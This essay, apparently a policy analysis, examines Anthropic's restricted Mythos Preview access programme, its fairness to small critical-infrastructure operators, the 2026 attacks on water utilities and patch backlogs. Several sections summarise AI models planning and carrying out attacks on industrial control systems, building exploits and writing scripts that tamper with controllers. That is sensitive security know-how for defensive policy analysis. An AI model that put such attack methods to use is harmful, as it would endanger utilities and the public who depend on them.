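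As a remedy, Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department tells companies how it views a planned collaboration. It issued several such letters quickly during the Covid pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter could limit what the partners share and how long their exclusive access lasts, but it would not settle whether a water utility should be protected before a bank.

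A conflict of interest can distort the choices even of people who mean well. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If Thompson is right, Anthropic's sincerity does not protect against this conflict, because people who are sure they are acting for safety may not look hard at a decision that also pleases an investor.

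### No accountability for omissions

An AI company's mistakes in granting access get more attention than its mistakes in withholding it. If Anthropic gives access to an organisation that lets thieves steal it, the story will be in the news within days. But if Anthropic leaves out the maker of a pump controller, and attackers use a flaw in that controller to shut down a waterworks eight months later, probably nobody will connect the two events. The company therefore has a strong incentive to be careful about whom it admits and a much weaker one to worry about whom it has missed. Ji and Lohn argue in CyberScoop that AI companies have reason to limit their liability and bad publicity, which is a narrower aim than securing the country.

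Anthropic has more responsibility to a utility it never dealt with than a bystander who fails to help, because Glasswing may well leave that utility worse off. Every patch that a Glasswing partner publishes adds to the danger for operators who are slow to install it. Anthropic's defenders might answer that it owes the utility nothing and that the utility is no worse off than before. Binoy Kampmark's *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge*, published in Scoop, rejects this kind of answer and accuses the company of manufacturing both "the danger and the cure". That accusation is too simple, since other developers were close behind and would have created much the same danger.

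Accountability of this kind requires a stated rule that outsiders can compare with what the company did. The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* explains that under US consumer law, a company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then breaks it can face action by the FTC for deceiving the public. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, has brought more than 120 compliance actions under a code that relies on this threat. Anthropic has never published a rule on which organisations come first, so it has no such commitment to break. Publishing even a rather poor rule would help the organisations left out, because they could argue that Anthropic had misapplied it or should change it.

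*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that different democratic traditions all treat public challenge as a check on error and exclusion, and considers how companies could allow such challenges. The independent audits and published performance figures that Lie and Schneier call for would also give challengers evidence to use.

### Dependence on a few companies

An operator that relies on one company's model can lose access to it for reasons that have nothing to do with the operator. This happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access on national-security grounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU agency ENISA was cut off, while Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept the preview version. Constantin writes that access followed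 "the export rule, not merit". The government later revoked the restrictions.

This is the clearest documented case of the dependence critics describe, and a government caused it. Moving the choice from Anthropic to officials in Washington might worsen that dependence for a European hospital. Companies also draw geopolitical lines themselves. Mosk compares Anthropic's ban on firms controlled from China or Russia to an export control, because both divide a strategic technology along those lines.

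Bulelani Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, links access to AI models with institutional capacity. A country whose agencies can't check and repair the vulnerabilities a model finds would still depend on others even with secure access.

Anthropic itself depends on other companies. According to Lichtenberg, its prospectus warns that the cloud providers it rents computers from may put their own needs or those of other customers first. A utility that plans its defence around Mythos therefore relies on Anthropic, at least one cloud provider and the US government.

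### Does competition spread the power?

OpenAI has presented its programme as an alternative to Anthropic's hand-picked list. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* quotes OpenAI's promise to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". OpenAI has since reserved its newest security model for a small number of approved customers, so it now also decides who gets access.

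A second gatekeeper still helps, because an organisation that one company rejects can apply to the other. How much it helps depends on how good the other company's model is. Mosk cites a US government test of exploit-building in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so nobody controls access to it. Ji and Lohn mention early research suggesting that it might match the American models, but judging by these scores it was well behind, at least at building exploits.

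Having two gatekeepers helps most when one company has misjudged a good applicant, and least when the applicant is small, poor or foreign. A small water utility, with few security staff and no widely used code of its own, is the most likely to be turned down by both companies for the same reason. Both companies are American, so a single US government order could stop a foreign operator from using either.

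Each additional company that decides who gets access also gives attackers another chance, because they only have to deceive one. If a third and a fourth company offer similar models, defenders will get access more easily, but each company's vetting will protect the public less.

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes that the companies act together instead. Glasswing would become an independent body with its own board and funding, and every leading developer would join. The model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every US nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident because another meltdown anywhere would have hurt them all. The essay also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel.

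A common body would make it harder for an attacker to seek out the most careless company. But an organisation the body rejected would have nowhere else to apply. Singh's charge of a joint refusal to deal is weak against Anthropic alone, but it would also be much stronger against a common body, because competitors would be deciding together whom to exclude.

### Which complaints remain if the companies choose well?

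If Anthropic's list had been exactly the one a well-informed and impartial panel would have drawn up, the complaint about conflicts of interest would be much weaker, because the harm critics fear from those conflicts is a bad list. The conflicts would still give outsiders a reason to distrust the list, since they could not tell that it was good.

Accountability would still matter if a company chose well, because even the best list makes some organisations wait. Those that know they are waiting, and why, can take precautions. A hospital might disconnect old equipment from its network or press a supplier to apply for a place on the list. It can't plan this way if the company publishes no rule and gives no reasons.

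A good list would hardly change dependence on the company. The next chief executive would not have to follow it, and it would not have kept ENISA's access open in June.

Whether a company needs a public mandate to decide which infrastructure is protected first depends on an older disagreement about private power. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026) notes that much criticism of privatisation concerns its results, such as its effect on welfare, and reviews two books that look for something wrong with it in principle. Someone who cares only about results would have little objection if the company chose well, but someone who thinks decisions about public safety need public authorisation would object even to a perfect list of priorities.

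Glasswing differs from the usual example, a private prison, because Anthropic did not take over work that a government had been doing. But a government that hires a prison company can set conditions in the contract and refuse to renew it. In April 2026, no public body had a contract of that kind with Anthropic.

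## Which critical systems have been left to wait?

A critical system can miss the benefit of early access even if nobody meant to exclude it. A model may be worse at searching a pump controller's software for flaws than a web browser's. Or the model may work well enough, but the operator has nobody who can run it or act on what it finds. A small waterworks may face both problems, and solving one does little to solve the other.

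### Why models may search specialised software less well

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Lie and Schneier argue that language models do best on material that resembles their training data. For code, that means popular open-source projects, the major browsers, common web frameworks and the Linux kernel. Their training data includes much less of the software inside industrial controllers, medical devices, regional banks and older embedded systems. Lie and Schneier expect that Mythos Preview, without expert guidance, would be "least able to find or exploit bugs" in such software.

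Attackers using the same model would also find less in these systems, but one who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks and leave the reasoning to it. An engineer who has spent ten years programming pump controllers knows which commands a controller accepts and which of them are dangerous. Anthropic's engineers mostly lack that knowledge, so they can't check these systems as thoroughly as they check a browser. An attacker with expertise may therefore gain much more from the model than defenders who scan without it.

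Defenders can bring expertise too, and the company that makes a controller usually knows it better than any attacker does. The argument is strongest where the maker has no access to a capable model, has stopped supporting the product, or hasn't looked for flaws.

David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at the US agency CISA from 2021 to 2024, writes in *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (HSToday) that industrial equipment communicates through protocols such as Modbus and DNP3, which are rare in general training data. He adds that an attacker also has to understand particular makers' controllers and how one piece of physical equipment depends on another.

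Mussington thinks this gap is temporary. He points to AgentFlow, a project in which researchers put a mid-range open-weight model inside a harness, which is software that divides up the work and coordinates several copies of the model. The system found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser, and Google confirmed them all. He expects that if a good harness can make up for a weaker model on browsers, one built with industrial knowledge will eventually do the same for control systems.

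A commenter on Lie and Schneier's essay raised a different objection, asking whether anyone needs a model as strong as Mythos to find flaws in industrial, medical or regional banking software, which is often very insecure. The objection is fair, because a model that is relatively poor at a type of software can still find many flaws in it if enough of them are easy to find. In that case, the gap in training data protects these systems less than it seems to, and their makers could have started looking for flaws with models already on sale.

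### How models perform against industrial systems

Early results fitted the argument quite well. Mussington reported in May 2026 that frontier models completed an average of 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems. He proposed that governments move from monitoring the danger to deploying defences when that average reaches 4 steps.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks that AISI used to test AI models. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They got further with more computing power, and each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Their scores were low, but a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed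 the attacks on both networks.

An older experiment shows how much a defender can do with expert help. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders imitate attacks to see which ones their systems would fail to stop or notice, and do so again after making changes. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the researchers built ready-made tools that let the model turn a request in ordinary English into a chain of attack steps. PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

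In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method. This was resourceful, but Windows is well known, so the episode is weak evidence that the model understood the water plant. Anthropic also says neither it nor PNNL could have done the experiment alone, because the laboratory had the expertise and the realistic test plant. This supports Lie and Schneier's view that specialists make a large difference.

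Newer models seem to need less help, though the results are mixed. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests by the security company Forescout in which Claude adapted a known exploit for an industrial controller. Claude still faced significant hurdles without human guidance.

A month later, the consulting firm Booz Allen published a result that is harder to reconcile with the argument about training data. It tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with unfamiliar industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Staff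 at a working plant might notice such an attack and cut the connection, but they would have little time to do so.

The study by the security company Frenos was larger but tested only planning. Sabin, who covered it on 21 October, reports that it included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan from information about a target. Behind the three models that succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, the results varied widely:

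| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, three frontier models did worse than a model anyone can download. Their safeguards may have made them refuse some requests, or they may have been worse at the task. Outsiders can't find out which explanation is right because Frenos withheld the models' names. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers used a fairly simple harness and that a better one could have raised the scores.

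The Frenos test also resembles the situation that worried Lie and Schneier, because the researchers supplied the knowledge about the target and the model did the planning. The model succeeded 90% of the time under those conditions, but it might do badly without any information about the plant.

Together, these results make it hard to argue that the strongest models can't handle industrial networks. They are weaker evidence that the models can find new flaws in a product so that its maker can fix them, which is the main purpose of early access. Moving through a network, adapting a known exploit and planning an attack are different skills from finding an unknown flaw in a controller's firmware, the software built into the device. A model might be good at those three and still miss more flaws in a controller than in a browser. The tests also covered only industrial systems, so the original argument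 may still hold for medical-device firmware and regional banking software.

### From reaching a controller to causing damage

An attacker who can send commands to a water plant still has to know which ones would do harm. Opening a valve may achieve nothing if a safety device closes it again. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge of the physical process as the main barrier to serious damage. The article also describes an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which attackers used Claude and GPT models.

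The security company Kaspersky expects the barrier to weaken. According to Help Net Security, it believes that industrial firms are using public AI models to solve operational problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge those models accumulate. This prediction depends on AI companies training their models on what those customers type.

Obscurity also used to give industrial systems some protection. According to experts in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), the expertise and effort these systems demand often discouraged hackers, and AI is removing that obstacle. The experts also say AI gives defenders abilities they never had before. But many small operators have no one who can use those abilities.

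### Does Project Glasswing protect those already protected?

Mussington argues that "Project Glasswing protects the protected" and fails the operators most exposed to attack: water utilities in smaller communities, rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers. These organisations have pumps, turbines or treatment processes to protect, but no dedicated security team that could run an advanced model. He says that giving the best defensive tools only to organisations that are already good at defence widens the gap between them and these operators.

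Mussington bases this on the launch partners. The unnamed first members could have included an operator, but Anthropic described them as builders and maintainers of critical software, so a rural water utility was probably not among them.

The charge is weaker if these operators have nobody who could run Mythos Preview, because offering it to them in April would then have achieved very little. A waterworks with one part-time computer technician needs someone to investigate the model's findings, contact the supplier and test the fix. The operators Mussington described already lacked staff before access to the model became a problem. Whether public money could pay for that help is a separate question.

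Recent survey data gives an indirect idea of how stretched operators are. In *New report urges stronger OT security*, the website The IT Nerd (2026) describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which calls for more funding for under-resourced operators. The report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Thin staffing is probably part of the reason, because running a plant by hand takes people. However, a village waterworks with a few hand-operated valves may cope better than a large automated plant.

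Defenders of Glasswing can reply that a small operator does not need the model if its suppliers have it. A rural telephone company that uses Cisco's routers can install Cisco's fixes without hiring anyone to search for flaws.

This reply is convincing for widely used software, but not for specialised equipment whose makers are outside the programme. It also fails when the weakness is in how somebody set up the equipment. If a technician connects a controller to the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can get in, even if the maker has repaired every flaw in its software.

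### How far the June expansion met the charge

Anthropic's June expansion addressed part of Mussington's criticism. He had objected that every launch partner was American and that no European cybersecurity agency was among them. Anthropic then added organisations from other countries and from sectors such as power and water, and reportedly gave access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

It is much less clear whether the expansion reached the operators he was worried about. Many of the new members were vendors, and no rural cooperative serves anywhere near the 100 million people in Anthropic's estimate. If one of the new water-sector members makes pump controllers, thousands of small utilities may have benefited indirectly. The expansion therefore did more to narrow the gaps between sectors than the gap between large and small organisations.

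Since October, small utilities have been able to apply on their own for Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier. They no longer need to be chosen, but they still have to find somebody to do the work. The AI companies seem to recognise this. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, they and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter calling on frontier AI companies to give defenders, especially infrastructure providers, "significant funding, training, and hands-on support". The letter contained no commitments, deadlines or sums of money.

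### The attacks on US water systems

Small water utilities were already under attack when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That same day, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, programmable logic controllers at drinking-water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). These controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Help Net Security reports that the campaign began by March at the latest and needed no exploit, because the attackers used the manufacturers' own configuration software.

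A larger wave of attacks came in late July, disrupting more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on the 26th and 27th. Breached.Company reports that the attackers took a treatment plant in the town of Braham offline and that another town, Maple Plain, declared a local emergency. Utilities in at least seven states had contacted the FBI by 30 July, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* mentions reports of attacks in 12 states. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector that month. That figure counts targets, so fewer utilities may have been disrupted.

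The attackers used the internet to reach two older models of Rockwell Automation controller, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and some could no longer control it. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and lost water pressure. Losing pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. At least one organisation found changes to its controllers' programs at several sites.

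CISA (2026) said the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to run equipment by hand for long periods. Staff isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall in between. Some utilities may not have known about these connections. CISA warned that vendors and contractors sometimes install modems that never appear in a utility's records, and told even well-run utilities to check for them. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let attackers reuse a method that had worked once.

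Investigators had not publicly named anyone responsible for the Minnesota attacks by the end of July, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. In August, Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that authorities suspected groups linked to Iran.

### Where the AI-generated script fits in

The evidence that attackers used AI comes mainly from a separate federal warning issued in August, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). It describes attackers who use internet scanning services to find poorly protected Siemens controllers, then use AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and programs. The scripts rely on a free, public software library and look like ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers also exploit known vulnerabilities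 and default passwords.

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They think the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The activity was mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

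Axios refers to an attack on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script, but the federal documents do not show that AI caused the floods and pressure losses of July. The July notice concerns Rockwell controllers and does not mention AI, while the August warning concerns Siemens controllers. The August warning lists water among the most targeted sectors, so attackers may well have used AI against water utilities too. The public evidence shows attackers preparing to cause damage with AI, but does not show that they have done so.

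Early access to Mythos Preview, which can find undiscovered vulnerabilities, would probably not have stopped the July attacks, because the attackers did not need one. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet and setting strong passwords would have helped far more. The engineering firm 1898 & Co. notes in its advisory that the August warning names no new vulnerability either. The warning also does not show that anyone misused an access programme, because the agencies do not identify the model, and ordinary models can easily write a script around a public library.

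The attacks are evidence against using size to decide who needs protection. CISA said the attackers were targeting water organisations "of all sizes". A list ranked by how many people one attack could affect would put each of the Minnesota towns near the bottom, yet attackers disrupted more than 30 systems there in two days.

The agencies' August warning also describes AI supplying part of an attacker's expertise, which puts specialised equipment within reach of many more people. Lie and Schneier imagined an attacker who was already an expert and used a model to do more, so their worry looks too mild in this respect.

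Small operators may not have long before freely available models get much stronger. In July, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or somewhat later, since Mythos was an unusually large advance. A utility that could first apply for access in October may therefore have had little or no head start.

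## Does early access lead to repaired systems?

On 22 May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

That total counts discoveries, and Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been repaired. Its public dashboard covers only open-source software. Still, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Both fit Mosk's finding that firms with access fixed flaws as quickly as before. The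 big software makers therefore probably repaired much of what they found, but outsiders can't measure how much.

### What happened to the open-source flaws

The record is better for open-source projects, which Anthropic searches itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard that counts flaws at each stage from discovery to repair. A flaw is verified once an outside security firm has reproduced it, disclosed once the project's maintainers have received a private report, and patched once they have released a fix. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November with figures for 22 May from Anthropic's update and Help Net Security.

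| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Verified as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, disclosed without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, up from 6% in May. The patched flaws made up less than 2% of everything the models had found. The backlog also grew. In the 23 weeks between May and November, the models produced about 640 new candidate flaws a week, Anthropic disclosed about 150, and maintainers patched about 23.

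The 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are. Many of the reports were recent, and some of the unchecked ones will be false alarms. A maintainer may also accept that a flaw is real but leave it unfixed because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic probably misses some patches too, since projects often fix flaws without announcing it. In May the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only patched flaws.

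Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so perhaps half the backlog is less urgent than it first appears. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's own detailed ledger listed 202. The counts show that the backlog is large, but they are too inconsistent to measure it precisely.

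The shortage of people to check the models' findings, which Anthropic blames for the backlog, explains only part of it. Outside firms had verified 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the rest were bugs that maintainers already knew about. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

Maintainers are short of time too. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers struggling with many poor reports from AI agents. Anthropic's reports are much better, but some maintainers asked the company to send them more slowly so they had time to design patches.

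Slowing down is risky because other people are searching the same code. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases did no harm, but if a maintainer or another researcher can find a flaw while Anthropic's report waits in a queue, an attacker may be able to as well.

Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw can change the code themselves. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, which scans a company's own code and suggests fixes, had used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or thirty times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched Anthropic's findings. The comparison is rough, because the flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious. But it supports Anthropic's decision to start with software makers and suggests that a company's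 control over the code can matter more to repair than having the strongest model.

### OSS Scanner

In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, a free service meant to get around the shortage of reviewers. The company's strongest models scan a project at intervals and send reports directly to its maintainers, without a human checking them first. Each report describes the suspected flaw, explains how to reproduce it and, where possible, suggests a fix.

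The early results are good. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scans, covering 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw at once.

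OSS Scanner should tell maintainers about flaws sooner, but it does not give them more time to fix those flaws, and they also have to check the reports. Anthropic seems to understand this, since it says on the *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects can pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones. An overstretched volunteer who maintains an important library alone is therefore not the intended user, although the risk may be greatest there.

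The rules for admission also favour popular software. Anthropic considers how many people and other projects depend on the code, whether attackers can reach it remotely, and which sectors rely on it for security. These criteria are reasonable, and some infrastructure software should meet them. Anthropic's dashboard already lists high-severity flaws in open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and in DHIS2, which many health ministries use to manage patient and public-health records. But most controller firmware is not open source, so OSS Scanner can't help with it.

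### Why installation takes longest

A patch may have to pass through several organisations before it protects anyone. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake banking site look genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw. But if a manufacturer has built wolfSSL into a device that connects a pumping station to its control room, the manufacturer must add the new version to its firmware, test it and release it, and then the utility must install that firmware. The dashboard counts the flaw as patched as soon as wolfSSL's maintainers release their fix. Anthropic does not count installations, and warns that releasing a patch does not guarantee that it will be widely installed.

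The last step, installing the fix, is slowest in a plant that must run continuously. While a treatment works restarts the controller for its chlorine pumps, staff have to run the dosing by hand or switch to a spare controller if they have one. They also need to know that the new firmware will not change a setting or respond a fraction of a second later than the old version. Ideally they would test it first on identical equipment, which a small utility rarely owns. Some equipment makers also withdraw support from customers who install software without the maker's approval.

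Many plants therefore wait for a planned shutdown to install patches. If a plant shuts down every March and the supplier releases a patch in April, the vulnerability stays open for eleven months. Waiting may still be the right decision, because a bad patch can stop the pumps immediately and an attacker may never find the plant. In the meantime, the operator can put a firewall in front of the controller or disconnect it from the internet.

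Anthropic has started to focus more on this step. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on the same day as OSS Scanner, gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure for others. The founding partners include the industrial-security companies Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and Rockwell Automation, whose controllers the July attackers disrupted. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that it is unclear how these companies will test and install fixes without interrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

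Engineers could also test patches on a simulated plant like the one Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used to imitate attacks. The simulation would need to closely match the real plant's equipment, which differs from one waterworks to the next.

### How much can defenders repair in 6 to 12 months?

On 2 June, Anthropic estimated that many rivals would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. As a made-up example of what this would mean for a backlog, suppose defenders start that day with 10,000 known flaws and can fix 200 a week.

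The defenders have fixed 5,200 flaws after 26 weeks and all of them after 50. If the rivals catch up at the early end of Anthropic's range, 4,800 flaws are still open, but if they catch up at the late end, the defenders have finished about two weeks before.

Installation time makes the result worse. If operators take 13 weeks to install each patch, only the 2,600 patches from the first 13 weeks are in place at the half-year mark. Operators install the last ones in week 63, after the late end of the range. If the models keep finding 100 new flaws a week, the backlog shrinks by only 100 a week and takes 100 weeks to clear.

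The order of repair can matter more than the speed. If defenders fix the 5,200 most dangerous flaws first, the 4,800 that remain may be mostly minor. If they fix flaws in the order they are reported, almost half of the worst ones will still be open. Inflated severity ratings therefore also do damage by making the worst flaws harder to pick out.

The assumed rate of 200 fixes a week looks too high for volunteer maintainers and too low for companies. At the open-source rate of 23 a week, maintainers would fix only about 600 of the 10,000 flaws in half a year. Claude Security's customers, at a combined 700 a week, would fix all 10,000 in about 14 weeks.

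### Have the rivals caught up?

The earliest date in Anthropic's estimated range was 2 December 2026. By then OpenAI had caught up with the April version of Mythos, probably with GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Astra models had also beaten AISI's Zero Energy network, which *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as the most difficult the institute has built. The estimate has come true only in part, because it was about "many" companies and only one has caught up.

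OpenAI's progress also did not end the defender's window, because OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber tools too. The danger Anthropic described was a model this strong without safeguards, which is most likely to be an open-weight model.

In July, those models were still well behind. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

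AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. This was good for organizations that patch slowly, and it shows that an open-weight developer can choose to give defenders more time. But the protection is fragile, because someone with enough skill and computing power may be able to train the ability back in, and the next developer may not make the same choice.

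How long the restriction can last depends on how far open-weight models are assumed to lag behind. By AISI's estimate, they should match the April version of Mythos by November 2026 at the latest. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and adding those months moves the date to between March and June 2027. The July scores and Moonshot's decision support the later dates, while OpenAI's rapid progress supports the earlier ones. A patch that a plant plans to install at its shutdown next March may therefore come too late.

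### Aisle's replication with small models

Some security researchers think the restriction never protected much. In April, the security company Aisle tested this by giving the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes what the models received and found.

The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. The faulty function copies data from a network message into a space that is too small for it. Aisle gave eight models only this function, explained that it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview.

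The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b produced the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 got part of the way. Another model, which had done very well on FreeBSD, labelled the faulty code "robust". When Aisle later tested six models on the repaired FreeBSD function, only one correctly identified it as fixed in every run.

Building the attack was harder still. The FreeBSD flaw leaves room for about 300 bytes of an attacker's data, but the full attack needs more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution. Several produced other workarounds, but Aisle did not test them.

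The main objection is that Aisle had already done the hardest part of the search by giving the models the right function. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Fort's own article acknowledges that the tests do not show open models discovering and exploiting such a flaw from start to finish.

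Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gives some idea of how much the head start mattered. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole OpenBSD file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts, and none gave a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function every time but treating it as the main problem only once. The other four included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both leading commercial models at the time, so the failures were not limited to cheap models. However, eight attempts is very few compared with the thousand or so that Anthropic made on OpenBSD.

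In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort replied that critics were confusing these small experiments with Aisle's full system, which combines several models with software that directs the search and checks the results. Since mid-2025, that system has found over 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 in a single OpenSSL security release. Aisle sells the system, so it has an interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. But the OpenSSL findings came before Mythos Preview, so they did not depend on it.

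Aisle's work shows that a skilled team could find serious flaws without Mythos, and that a cheap model can do much of the analysis once somebody has narrowed the search. It does not show that a beginner could do the same, so restricting Mythos probably delayed unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, who could already have built something similar. A software maker with good engineers but no place in Glasswing also had less reason to wait for access.

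### Which limits come from the programmes being voluntary?

A company that runs a voluntary programme can narrow it, charge more for it or end it. The free credits for Mythos Preview covered only the preview period. Anthropic says it may change the admission rules for OSS Scanner, and that how often it scans will depend partly on demand. A hospital supplier can't safely plan three years of security work around either the credits or the scans. Public programmes can change too, as the cuts at CISA showed, but a law could fix the terms for some years and require notice of changes.

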